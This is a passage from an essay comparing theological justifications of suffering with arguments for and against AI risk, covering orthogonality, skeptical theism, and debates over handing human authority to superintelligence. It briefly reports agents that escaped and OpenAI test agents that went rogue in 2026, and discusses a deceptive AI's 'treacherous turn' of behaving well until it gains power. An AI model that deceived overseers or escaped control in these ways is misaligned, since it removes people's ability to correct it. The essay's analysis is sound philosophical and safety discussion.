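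For the third, Carlsmith borrows a warning that rationalists call "privileging the hypothesis". If any of a million people might have committed a murder, a detective needs some evidence before singling out Mortimer Snodgrass, because without it the chance that he did it is one in a million. Carlsmith suggests that "this is good" is often like "Mortimer did it", because things could be arranged in a vast number of ways and, on most people's ethics, few of them are good. He adds that few are actively evil either, so before looking we should expect something blank, which may still be bad for us if it uses up what we need.

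He illustrates the weak point with a box of sand. Someone shakes the box, and we have to guess whether the result is good. It almost certainly isn't if only a sandcastle counts as good, and almost certainly is if anything except a sandcastle counts. An ethics concerned only with preventing suffering is the serious version of the second case. Most arrangements of matter don't suffer, so a person with that ethics should start out as an optimist and would consider an empty universe a very good outcome. Yudkowsky thinks value is "fragile", meaning that a good future needs many things to be right at once.

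Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that there are ten features a future might have, and that an unguided process produces each of them with a probability of one half, independently of the others. If a good future needs all ten, its probability is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024, or about 0.1 per cent.

If any one of the ten is enough, the probability is 1 − 1/1024, or about 99.9 per cent. The process is the same in both cases, and only the standard of goodness has changed.

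The assumption that the features arise independently matters just as much. If a single cause tends to produce all ten together, the first figure could rise from 0.1 per cent to nearly 50 per cent. People who care about the future are such a cause, because someone who wants a world with friendship usually wants beauty and freedom too. Carlsmith makes the related point that natural selection made our values and our surroundings together, so it is no coincidence that we value things like love and friendship and also find them around us. Yudkowsky fears that an AI will not inherit those values. That is a claim about how people make AIs, so counting the arrangements of sand cannot establish it.

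Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument is not rigorous. "Mortimer didn't do it" is also a hypothesis, and it is almost certainly true, so the claim that most hypotheses are false has to be limited to "particular" ones. He concedes that "particular" may mean little more than "unlikely".

### From nature to intelligence

The young Yudkowsky distrusted nature but trusted intelligence. He reasoned that if there were real moral values, a superintelligence would probably discover them. He now accepts the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

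Yudkowsky and Soares defend the thesis in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their book. They imagine a person who can feed her family only by selling tiny titanium cubes. She will work out how to make as many as she can, and she will keep going even though cubes are boring. So a mind can contain all the reasoning that efficient cube-making requires. They then imagine a second mind, with no family to feed, in which the same reasoning directly controls its actions. It would be just as competent, and the dullness of cubes would not stop it either. Such an AI could "ace a written exam on ethics", but its answers would not influence what it did.

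In the same supplement, two birds discuss aliens. Their species feels that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones, so thirteen is right and nine is wrong. One bird expects that any sufficiently thoughtful alien would come to see this. The other replies that aliens could learn to calculate which nests are correct without wanting to live in one.

Carlsmith traces the idea to Hume, who held that reason is the slave of the passions. A person can use her intelligence to learn new facts or to see that two of her aims conflict. But if this leads her to give up one aim, he argues, she does so for the sake of another she already had. On this view, greater intelligence makes a mind better at reaching its ends but does not make those ends good.

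The orthogonality thesis is a weaker claim than people sometimes think. Yudkowsky and Soares state that it implies nothing about how hard it is to create an AI with one goal or another. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* makes the same point, claiming only that paperclip-makers and kindly AIs are both possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then acting as if they had established a much stronger one, that intelligence and motivation have almost no connection and alignment is therefore extremely unlikely.

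There is a parallel with the free will defence, although neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky draws it. Plantinga needed only one consistent story to answer Mackie. Similarly, one coherent description of a superintelligent cube-maker is enough to refute the claim that a superintelligence must be good. Neither story has to be likely, so neither is evidence of what is likely. To predict disaster, Yudkowsky and Soares need another premise. They hold that gradient descent, the usual automatic training procedure, makes only complex, weird and unintended preferences especially easy to instil. Researchers can test that premise on real systems, and the prediction depends on it far more than on the cube example.

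### Moral realism as a reason to trust AI

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If they are correct, and if reasoning can discover moral facts, then a sufficiently intelligent AI might discover them the way it discovers mathematical facts. A machine built to make paperclips might work out what it ought to do and change its behavior accordingly.

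Carlsmith thinks that a person who expects reason to bring goodness into the world has not been thorough enough in her atheism, even if she no longer expects the whole of nature to be good. He is arguing against non-naturalist realism, which places moral facts outside the natural world. If its defenders say that moral facts have no effect on nature, then nothing connects those facts with our moral intuitions, and we have no more reason to trust our intuitions than a paperclip-maker has to trust its own. If they say instead that reason puts us in touch with moral facts, then aliens and AIs should come to agree with us about morality as they would about arithmetic. That would be comforting, but it is a bold prediction with little science behind it.

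Carlsmith acknowledges that few moral realists would leave the machines to reason their way to goodness. Many would say that a superintelligence will know what is good but may not care about it, just as people sometimes decide they ought to give money away and then keep it. Realists who take this view have to worry about alignment as much as Yudkowsky does.

One realist answer to the charge is that moral facts may be no stranger than mathematical ones. Any advanced reasoner would probably arrive at something equivalent to the whole numbers, and nobody considers that expectation theistic. Some moral principles may be just as likely to be discovered, such as those that allow very different agents to live alongside one another. A reader who defended this view against Carlsmith thought it the stronger form of realism, but added that it does not solve the problem of AI risk.

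Another answer is that imagining a brilliant paperclip-maker proves very little about what would happen if people actually built a mind vastly more capable than any human. Such a mind could reason about anything, so we would expect it to work out that evolution is true. A realist may expect it to work out in the same way that some goals are not worth pursuing.

Whether that discovery would change its behaviour depends on whether moral internalism is true. This is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has at least some motive to do it. Yudkowsky rejects internalism in a list of premises, reproduced by Caplan (2016), that also includes the claim that AIs are "not automatically nice". Even if internalism is true, the motive may be too weak to change what an AI does. A machine with a faint motive to be kind and an overwhelming desire for paperclips would still make paperclips.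 An AI might also predict every moral judgement that people make without making any of its own, in which case internalism would not imply that it has any motive to act morally.

The realist's reply should make a confident pessimist a little less confident, but it gives nobody a good reason to skip alignment work. The comparison with theism does not refute realism, because a view can resemble belief in God and still be true. It does apply to people who accept realism because life would seem meaningless without it. Carlsmith rejects that reason, though he says that his own deepest moral experiences feel more like perceiving something than inventing it.

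### Objections to deep atheism

Carlsmith's most important doubt about the outlook he describes is that evidence quickly overwhelms priors. He points out that most people are not called Joe, but he can tell you that he is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a hundred is called Joe, and that people with other names introduce themselves as Joe once in ten thousand times. When he says "I'm Joe", the odds go from 99 to 1 against to about 100 to 1 in favour. If one remark can shift the odds that far, we should judge AI systems by examining the ones people have built, not by how few of all possible minds are good.

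Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues from evidence of this sort. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned". He says he would probably choose what the model Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average human being would want. But he remains very worried about future systems. The agents that escaped in 2026 did so after he wrote this, which shows that new evidence can also make things look worse.

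Carlsmith also thinks Yudkowsky conflates two claims. The first is that wishes are not evidence, which any careful reasoner should accept. The second is that particular things, such as one's parents, the government or scientific institutions, deserve little trust, a factual question on which careful reasoners can differ. Yudkowsky often treats people who disagree with him about the second as if they had failed to grasp the first. One example is his verdict on people who think the Second World War would have happened without Hitler.

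Carlsmith credits Kaj Sotala with the observation that vigilance uses up resources, so the mere possibility of danger does not justify it. We also have to consider how likely the danger is, how many resources vigilance would use, and whether our own checking would improve on the answer we already have. A child who doubts her parents' word that the ice is thick enough gains nothing by judging it herself if her judgement is worse than theirs. Yudkowsky's habit of checking everything himself makes sense only if he is right that he usually does better than the people he checks.

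In the next essay of the series, Carlsmith raises a larger problem with this distrust when he discusses the blogger Scott Alexander, who extends it to competition. Alexander thinks that anyone who sacrifices other values for power gains an advantage over rivals who will not, so neither evolution nor free markets will protect what we care about. His remedy is a single "Gardener" with authority over the whole universe, though he admits that this risks producing another Stalin. Carlsmith worries that people who distrust everything they do not control will end up wanting to control everything, and there are good historical reasons to fear people who want that.

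Carlsmith's most specific complaint is about an experiment Yudkowsky likes to cite, in which the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles from the groups with the smallest populations. According to Yudkowsky, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to restrain their breeding as an optimist might have expected. Carlsmith checked the cited paper and found that the low-population groups had lower average rates of cannibalism than the control groups. He found nothing about female larvae. A reader answered that the averages are misleading. Wade writes that some of the low-population groups did become more cannibalistic than the controls, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs.

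Yudkowsky was right that selection can produce cannibalism where people hope for restraint, but he presented one of several results as the only one, and the detail about females has no apparent support. These problems don't weaken the case for AI risk, but they do suggest that a writer wary of comforting stories can still be careless with a gruesome one.

Another reader objected to the idea of distrusting nature. He argued that trust and distrust are attitudes we take towards people, so to distrust nature is to treat it as a person. This would make deep atheism closer to theism than shallow atheism is. In his view, a thorough atheist would stop attributing thoughts and desires to nature, and then to governments, corporations and AI systems too.

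Most of deep atheism can be restated as claims about how likely various things are to go badly, just as a skater who says she does not trust the ice means that it may break. Yudkowsky says he does not believe the universe is evil. But this restatement leaves out the sense of betrayal, which does not apply to ice, and the suggestion in a phrase like "Nature was allowed to kill me" that some authority gave permission. The phrase may help a complacent reader feel the danger, but it should not make her think the danger is more probable.

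### Whether the case for AI risk needs the problem of evil

In *The Problem*, Rob Bensinger and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, set out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's argument that AI poses a risk of human extinction. They argue that AI will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals, and that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones. They think building it with the wrong goals would be lethal, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert the catastrophe.

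None of the five mentions God or the suffering of animals. A Christian who believes that God lets people bring disasters on themselves could accept them all, and an atheist could reject any of them. Caplan, an economist who debated the danger with Yudkowsky, agrees that AIs are not automatically nice but does not share his alarm. The journalist Jakub Kraus reviewed the 2025 book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) and found that its thesis depends on largely empirical open questions. The case for AI risk therefore does not logically depend on the problem of evil.

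The problem of evil helps answer one objection, the feeling some people may have that God, or the universe, would never let humanity destroy itself. What people and animals have already suffered is a strong reason not to rely on that feeling. This applies to believers too, because whatever limit God places on suffering has not ruled out plague or genocide.

Philo, Draper and Yudkowsky all refuse to assume a hidden protector. Philo and Draper start from known suffering and ask what kind of cause would make it least surprising. Yudkowsky instead starts from a cause with no concern for us and predicts what it will produce, so he has to know how that particular process works.

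Yudkowsky's life explains much of the connection. Carlsmith describes how Yudkowsky's break with his parents' religion destroyed his trust in the sanity of the people around him, a loss Yudkowsky considers necessary for becoming a rationalist. His brother Yehuda died at nineteen, and Yudkowsky wrote that his religious family had to make sense of the death while believing that a benevolent God had caused it. Unsurprisingly, given this history, he describes the dangers of AI in terms of a God who does not exist, though the history has no bearing on whether he is right about them.

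Carlsmith shares Yudkowsky's atheism, his doubts about moral realism and his wish to face hard truths, and he first came to worry about AI largely because of Yudkowsky. But he considers the claim that almost all advanced AIs will seek power in dangerous ways one of the weaker parts of the argument, and he sees the chance that it is false as an important source of hope. He and Yudkowsky disagree here about how AI systems will behave, which their shared view of God and nature cannot settle.

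## Justifications of suffering and their counterparts in AI optimism

Yudkowsky complained that people who trust technology assume it can never do anything really bad without some compensation. Believers have said much the same about God for centuries, and philosophers have worked out in detail what such claims need to succeed. Several of the main theodicies resemble arguments that people now make for AI. The technologists do not cite the theologians, so the comparison covers only the structure of their arguments. An argument about technology can resemble a bad theodicy and still be good.

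### The greater good and the best possible world

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz coined the word "theodicy" and used it as the title of a book in 1710. He argued that God, being perfectly good and wise, considered every possible world and created the best one. That world contains evil, but its parts are connected, so removing one evil would change many other things and make the world worse overall. Leibniz inferred from God's perfection that each evil must improve the world as a whole, but he did not claim that every event is good or that we can see how a particular evil contributes.

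Voltaire turned against this view after the earthquake of 1755 destroyed much of Lisbon. In his novel *Candide* (1759), the philosopher Pangloss defends syphilis by arguing that if Columbus had not caught it in America, Europe would have no chocolate. Later, a kind man named Jacques falls into the sea off Lisbon. Candide wants to jump in after him, but Pangloss stops him, arguing that the harbour exists so that Jacques can drown in it.

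Ships could have carried cocoa without the disease, and an omnipotent God could have arranged it. The drowning raises the practical worry that people who think everything is for the best will stop preventing harm. Leibniz himself rejected that attitude as lazy reasoning. He thought people should do all the good they can and only then leave the outcome to God.

The corresponding claim about AI is that disruption must be accepted to reach abundance. The best-known recent statement of it by the head of an AI company is *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He admits that there will be "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away", but says the world will be growing rich so quickly that it can consider policies it could never consider before. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had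 already gone further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argued that any delay would lead to the deaths of people whom AI might have saved, and called such deaths a form of murder.

Altman weighs benefits against harms, as a government does when it argues for a new railway. He does not claim that this is the best possible world. He makes abundance conditional on good governance and wants the alignment problem solved first. He also has an excuse that Leibniz's God lacks, because a company may be unable to produce the wealth without the job losses.

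Even so, a person weighing benefits against harms has to ask whether the harms are necessary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that deploying AI quickly brings gains of 100 and losses of 30, while deploying it more slowly brings gains of 90 and losses of 5. The fast plan is 70 better than having no AI, but the slow plan is 85 better. An optimist who compares the fast plan only with having no AI has not shown that its losses are necessary for abundance, since the slow plan avoids 25 of those losses and gives up only 10 in gains.

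Andreessen's point about delay belongs in the same calculation. If many patients would die waiting for a cure under the slow plan, its gains might be 70 rather than 90, and the fast plan would then be better. He has identified a real harm, but somebody has to estimate its size. The losses are uncertain too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) describes the heads of AI companies as divided over whether their technology will gut white-collar work or supercharge it.

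### Free will and misuse

The free will theodicy, unlike Plantinga's defence, claims that freedom is God's actual reason for permitting much of the evil we see. On this view, the murderer is to blame for the murder, and God permits it because people directing their own lives is a great good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what causes an evil from what justifies someone in allowing it. A free choice may explain why a crime happened without justifying a witness who could have stopped it but stood by. God could let a man decide to commit rape and then prevent the crime by making him twist his ankle on the way. Some theists reply that God values stable laws of nature, but one sprained ankle would hardly disturb them. The free will theodicy also depends on Plantinga's definition of freedom, which rules out actions determined by earlier causes. Many philosophers think such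 actions can be free.

Defenders of AI often blame its harms on the people who misuse it. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen argued that people have used tools for good and ill since they discovered fire. He granted that AI would help criminals, and proposed countering this by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. Altman thinks it very important to give users "a lot of freedom", within broad bounds that society decides. Some executives say that "AI should be just a tool". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls this a slogan. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he complains that the rivals who repeat it do nothing different in their products.

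Some harms fit the argument from misuse well. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites in October 2026. The hacker is plainly to blame. But the article also mentions the hundreds of OpenAI test agents that went rogue in July, though nobody had misused them. Altman calls social media feeds misaligned AI because they keep people scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides what they want in the long run, and scrolling through a feed isn't misuse either. These harms are a problem for the argument from misuse, just as earthquakes are a problem for the free will theodicy.

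The question about the twisted ankle also applies to developers. A company can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts or keep a model to itself. If it releases a system that it knows will help burglars, the burglars are guilty of burglary, but the company still has to justify the release.

A developer has a better answer than God would, because she often cannot tell who is asking, whereas an omniscient God always could. A request to find a flaw in a piece of software may come from someone who wants to repair it or from someone who wants to break in. In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes an urgent effort to disclose flaws that AI systems had found in the core infrastructure of the internet. He presents it as a race to use an ability for good before malicious people use it for harm. A company that cannot separate the good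 uses from the bad may reasonably accept some misuse for the sake of defence.

### Soul-making and learning from shocks

The British philosopher John Hick developed the soul-making theodicy from an idea in Irenaeus, a second-century Christian bishop. Hick argued that God intended the world to be a place where people grow in character rather than a comfortable paradise, and that they become brave, patient and generous by dealing with danger and loss.

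An obvious objection is that God could have made people good from the start. Hick answers that a virtue someone earns through struggle is worth more than one she is given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes some tension between this answer and the belief that God's own virtues are perfect and unearned. Another objection is that suffering leaves many people bitter or broken. Hick replies that God offers an opportunity to grow but does not guarantee the result. This reply doesn't account for infants who die of disease or adults who die suddenly of a stroke, since they have no such opportunity.

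Altman says something similar about society. He expects that "we'll make plenty of mistakes and some things will go really wrong", but that people will learn and adapt quickly. Andreessen goes further in his manifesto, stating that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology has created.

Altman's claim is much more modest than Hick's. He only predicts that society will recover from mistakes. He does not think that they are good for us, or that anyone sends them to improve us. People can check his prediction against evidence, and he himself cites the fact that people found new work after the industrial revolution and that most people today have already got used to AI.

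In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, disputes the second. He says people are used to AI mainly in the sense that they have found ways to ignore it and get on with their day. If he is right, we can infer little from their calm about how they will cope when they can no longer ignore it.

The industrial revolution is better evidence, but it happened slowly. Altman suggests AI may soon allow a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month. Suppose people in the nineteenth century took thirty years to recognise a new danger in factories, argue about it and pass a law. If technology changes ten times as fast, a society would have to do the same in three years to keep up. Better tools might help people find dangers and draft laws sooner, but may not help them agree.

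Hick's difficulty with infants also has a counterpart here, because only survivors learn. Investigators have made flying much safer by studying crashes, but the passengers who died gained nothing from it. The rest of society can still benefit when a disaster is small enough, but Yudkowsky fears a mistake that leaves no one to learn from it. The record of human adaptation is a good reason to tolerate trial and error where errors are recoverable. But because that record includes only disasters that some people survived, we cannot infer from it whether an error with superintelligence would be recoverable.

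### Later compensation

Demea, a character in Hume's *Dialogues*, trusts that a future life will put present evils right. Modern versions of this argument hold that suffering on earth is finite, while life in heaven never ends and is better than anything we know, so the good eventually exceeds any amount of suffering. The philosopher Stephen Maitzen calls this the "Heaven Swamps Everything" theodicy. Stephen Davis, a Christian philosopher quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, believes that one day even the Holocaust will "pale into insignificance".

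Maitzen replies that compensating someone for suffering does not justify it. A father who beats his daughter and then buys her toys is trying to make it up to her, but the toys do not justify the beating. Heaven is a far greater gift, but it too would compensate for suffering without justifying it. If one person suffers a racist assault and another does not, and both reach heaven, we can still ask why God allowed the assault.

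Altman imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago looking at modern jobs and concluding that we have plenty of food and are playing games to entertain ourselves. He hopes that we would think the same about the jobs people will have a thousand years from now. Aksel Braanen Sterri considers the period in between in *AI and the Transition Paradox*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog. Sterri expects AI to generate enormous wealth, but says its immediate effect will be to take away most people's main source of income, along with whatever meaning, belonging and status they get from work.

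The religious version offers more in one respect, because the person who suffered is the one who enters heaven, whereas future wealth goes to whoever is alive and able to claim it. Medieval farmers never shared in modern wealth. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker grew much faster than wages in the first half century or so of Britain's industrial revolution. Many of the people who endured the change died before ordinary workers saw much benefit.

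Under the Kaldor–Hicks criterion in economics, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do so. Suppose that automatic translation saves a thousand customers £100 each, £100,000 in total, and costs a translator her £40,000 salary. The customers could repay her in full and still be £60,000 ahead, so the change passes the test even if they pay her nothing. Altman gives a reason to think that compensation will be affordable when he says that a richer world could consider new policies, but whether the translator receives any depends on taxes, insurance and votes.

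Maitzen's objection is much weaker if the translator does get the money. People often accept payment for lost income, and if she agreed to the terms in advance, few would say anyone had wronged her. The objection is far stronger when no payment could make up for the loss, as with the death of a child.

### Skeptical theism and deference to a superior mind

Skeptical theists offer no reason for suffering, because they doubt that we could recognise God's reasons. Wykstra revived this idea in 1984 with a principle called CORNEA. In the simple form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, an observation supports a belief only if it is reasonable to think we would probably have observed something different had the belief been false.

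Rowe looked for a good that would justify a fawn's suffering, found none, and took this as evidence that none exists. Wykstra thinks this was a mistake, because we would probably fail to see God's reason even if there were one. A baby cannot judge its parents' plans for its life, and Wykstra holds that our minds are at least that far below God's. On this view, Rowe's mistake is like that of a doctor who drops a needle, sees no germs on it and announces that it has none, even though a contaminated needle would look the same.

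Michael Bergmann argues that we have no good reason to think the goods we know about are representative of all the goods there are. A gardener can reasonably conclude that no hot pepper flowers in early spring if she has grown many kinds and none did, but not if she has grown only habaneros. Bergmann makes the same argument about evils, and about the ways in which a good can depend on someone's permitting an evil. He claims only that we cannot tell whether our samples are misleading.

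Rowe answered that a loving God would at least explain himself or comfort those who suffer. Skeptical theists reply that God's silence may also serve some good we do not know about.

If any horror may serve an unknown good, as this reply allows, it seems that we can never judge an event to be bad on the whole. Suppose a woman sees a child drowning in a pond. For all she knows, the child's death is necessary for something better, so it is unclear why she should pull the child out. McBrayer (2015), in *Sceptical theism*, includes this problem, known as moral paralysis, among the standard charges against the view, and Maitzen devotes a chapter to it, *The Moral Skepticism Objection to Skeptical Theism*. The philosopher Erik Wielenberg points out that God might also have an unknown reason to lie to us, in which case believers could not rely on his promises.

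A skeptical theist can say that the woman has a duty to save the child whatever the remote consequences. This view of duty is reasonable, but it raises the question of why God, who could also save the child, has no such duty. Theists usually answer that God's knowledge and his authority over creatures put him in a different position.

If we replace God with a superintelligence, the argument becomes a reason to let a machine decide. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo discusses a recent essay by Scott Alexander, the blogger who once wanted a "Gardener" to rule the universe. Alexander imagines a godlike AI whose makers are satisfied that it is fully aligned. He would let it choose a direction for humanity, and suggests simply telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo opposes such a "handover" and asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

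The matter became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, refusing to do so becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters argue, for example, that people should drive much less if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also cited Amodei's remark that society will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and an old Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

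Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared government by AI to autocracy and said that greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

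Commentators disagree about how far to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that it matches Amodei's other public statements and calls Axios's framing uncharitable. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Axios report gives some support to the denial, since it quotes Amodei as saying that there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. But the denial does not show what his employees think.

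Other companies used the occasion to declare their support for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz doubts that any of the companies has a workable plan for keeping control, apart from not building superintelligence.

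People can trust a self-driving car without understanding its decisions because they can count crashes per million miles, so the argument from self-driving cars does not depend on anything like skeptical theism. Skeptical theists often compare God to a chess grandmaster whose moves baffle a novice, but the novice has good reason to trust the grandmaster because she can see who wins. A government's performance is much harder to measure. People disagree about whether wealth is fairly shared and what a civilisation should aim at, so they would also disagree about whether an AI ruler was doing well. Its supporters could then no longer cite its record, and would have to claim that its reasons are beyond human understanding.

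Applied to AI, Wykstra's principle counts against deference. People can reasonably conclude that an AI is benevolent because it has always behaved well only if a malevolent AI would probably have behaved differently. A sufficiently clever malevolent AI would behave well until it had power, which is the treacherous turn that Danaher compared with skeptical theism. Its good behaviour would then be no better evidence of benevolence than the needle's clean look is evidence that it is sterile. Developers would need some test that a deceptive system would fail, perhaps one that examines its internal workings as well as its conduct.

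Believers also have a reason to trust God that does not apply to AI. God is defined as perfectly good, so anyone confident that he exists can be confident that his hidden reasons are good. The definition of superintelligence does not include goodness. Suppose that, after a handover, the AI closes every hospital in one country. People who have accepted that its reasons exceed their understanding cannot treat the closures as a sign that something has gone wrong, so they lose the chance to correct the AI when they need it. They could insist beforehand that it explain itself and remain open to correction, but then they would be supervising it rather than deferring to it.

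Some opponents would object even if the AI were certain to be good. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, protests against a future in which loving, paternalistic intelligences do everything essential and people merely enjoy the benefits. Amodei's comparison with autocracy rests on the similar thought that, if governing ourselves is part of a good life, even a perfect ruler would take something valuable from us.

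### Who suffers and who benefits

In Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov objects to God's plan even if it succeeds. He tells his brother Alyosha, a novice in a monastery, about a five-year-old girl whose parents beat her and shut her in a freezing outhouse all night, and about a general who has his dogs tear a serf boy to pieces in front of the boy's mother. Ivan grants that at the end of time everyone may understand why these things happened and rejoice together, but he wants no part in it and says he respectfully returns his ticket. He argues that the mother may forgive the general for her own grief but has no right to forgive him for what her son suffered. When Ivan asks whether Alyosha would agree to build a world of lasting happiness if he had to torture one child to do it, Alyosha says he would not.

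Ivan's complaint would stand even if the good greatly outweighed the harm, because the child suffers for something that other people enjoy. Some theodicies openly justify one person's suffering by the good it does for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Richard Swinburne's suggestion that God gave even the victims of the transatlantic slave trade the good of being of use, since their suffering allowed other people to respond virtuously. Laura Ekstrom finds this implausible, because a God who used people this way without their consent would violate their dignity. Many philosophers accept a victim-centred constraint, which requires that the suffering be good for the person who suffers, but not all theists agree with it.

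Marilyn McCord Adams, an American philosopher and Episcopal priest, defined horrendous evils as those that give a person who suffers or commits them reason to doubt whether her life could be a great good to her on the whole. Her examples include child abuse of the kind Ivan describes. Adams thought a good God would have to make each such person's life worth living for that person, and that outweighing the horror with later pleasures would not be enough. God would have to "defeat" the horror by making it part of something so good that the victim, looking back, would not wish it out of her life. She suggested that this might happen if victims came to see their suffering as a way of identifying with Christ, who also suffered. Adams was explaining how God could still be good to people who went through horrors, not why God allowed them.

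A few AI enthusiasts treat the whole human species as a means to something better. Teslo quotes Elon Musk's description of superintelligence spreading to the stars as "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Teslo has met people who would accept humanity disappearing if something better replaced it, though she thinks the view is uncommon. The view fails Adams's test because none of the people who disappeared would receive the good.

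More ordinary optimism about AI raises the same question on a smaller scale. *Digital intervention*, an essay in The Immanent Frame by two scholars of religion, describes workers in Bangladesh who label online videos as "toxic" or "safe" according to rules set in richer countries. They bear the distress of watching so that other people do not have to see the videos. The essay also points to the water and land that data centres use, and to the danger that AI will concentrate wealth in a few hands.

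Averages can hide who bears the burden. Altman says that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.000085 gallons of water, or roughly a fifteenth of a teaspoon. A billion such queries would use 85,000 gallons. That is little for a large country, but the water comes from particular places where the average user does not live. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. These figures measure worry rather than harm, but it is sensible for people to ask whether the burden will fall on them.

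Andreessen's manifesto cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations create, and infers that the rest flows to society. If the estimate holds for AI, it is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only the companies will gain. But "society" includes both the customers who save money on translation and the translator who loses her job, and the estimate does not show how the 98 per cent is divided between them. Altman wants superintelligence to be cheap and widely available. That would help a patient who cannot afford a doctor much more than it would help the translator, who would have cheap access to the system but would still have lost her job to it.

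Ivan's refusal is harder to apply to human beings than to God. A health ministry that approves a vaccine may know that it will kill one person in a million, and that the disease will kill thousands if the ministry refuses. Ivan could blame an omnipotent God for accepting such a bargain at all, because God could have had the happiness without the suffering, but the ministry cannot prevent both sets of deaths. Andreessen's complaint about delay is partly sound, because people are dying now of diseases that AI may help to cure, and each of them matters as much as a person whom a new technology harms.

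But supporters of vaccines do more than point to the total benefit. They test a vaccine before releasing it, ask for consent and, in many countries, compensate the people it injures. Most of those who take the risk also get the protection. The workers in Bangladesh and the people living beside a data centre bear burdens mainly for the benefit of others, and they may have had little say. An optimist who wants to answer Ivan can therefore share the gains with those people and give them a real chance to refuse.

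A government can give the translator money and new work, but it can do nothing for someone whom an AI system has already killed. A Christian who believes in the resurrection can at least hope that God will meet Adams's demand for that person, while someone whose hopes rest on future abundance has to accept that nobody will.

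## The belief that history has a built-in direction

People whose hopes rest on future abundance have to believe that history is heading towards it. Religious believers could trust God to ensure this. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, several European philosophers kept that confidence but gave God a smaller or vaguer role, arguing that nature or reason would bring about what individuals failed to do on purpose. Some AI enthusiasts now expect the laws of physics to do this.

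The belief is that history moves in a certain direction whatever particular people choose, and that it leads somewhere good. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a fixed direction could also lead to disaster.

### Kant's guarantee and Hegel's theodicy

In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of a 1795 essay, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that nature guarantees that nations will one day live in peace. He thought nature aimed at harmony among people "against their will and indeed through their discord". In his account, war scattered peoples across the earth, even to the Arctic, and forced each to form a state to defend itself against its neighbours. Later, states find that war is bad for trade and keep the peace "without any moral urge".

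Kant thought that even a race of intelligent devils could organise a state. Their constitution would have to set their selfish aims against one another, so that they behaved in public as if they had no bad intentions. In his view, people are selfish by nature but still have to design the constitution, which is within their power. Kant's devils need laws for their own preservation, and each is weak enough for the others to check. A similar balance among AI systems would require both conditions, and a superintelligence might not meet either.

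Kant wrote that we do not observe providence in nature but supply the idea from our own minds. He thought the guarantee of peace was too uncertain for predicting the future and showed only that peace is possible enough for us to have a duty to work for it. Wolfgang Ertl, in a study of Kant's guarantee, interprets it as the belief, which we may hold on moral grounds, that the author of the world knew that creating it would also bring about the supreme good.

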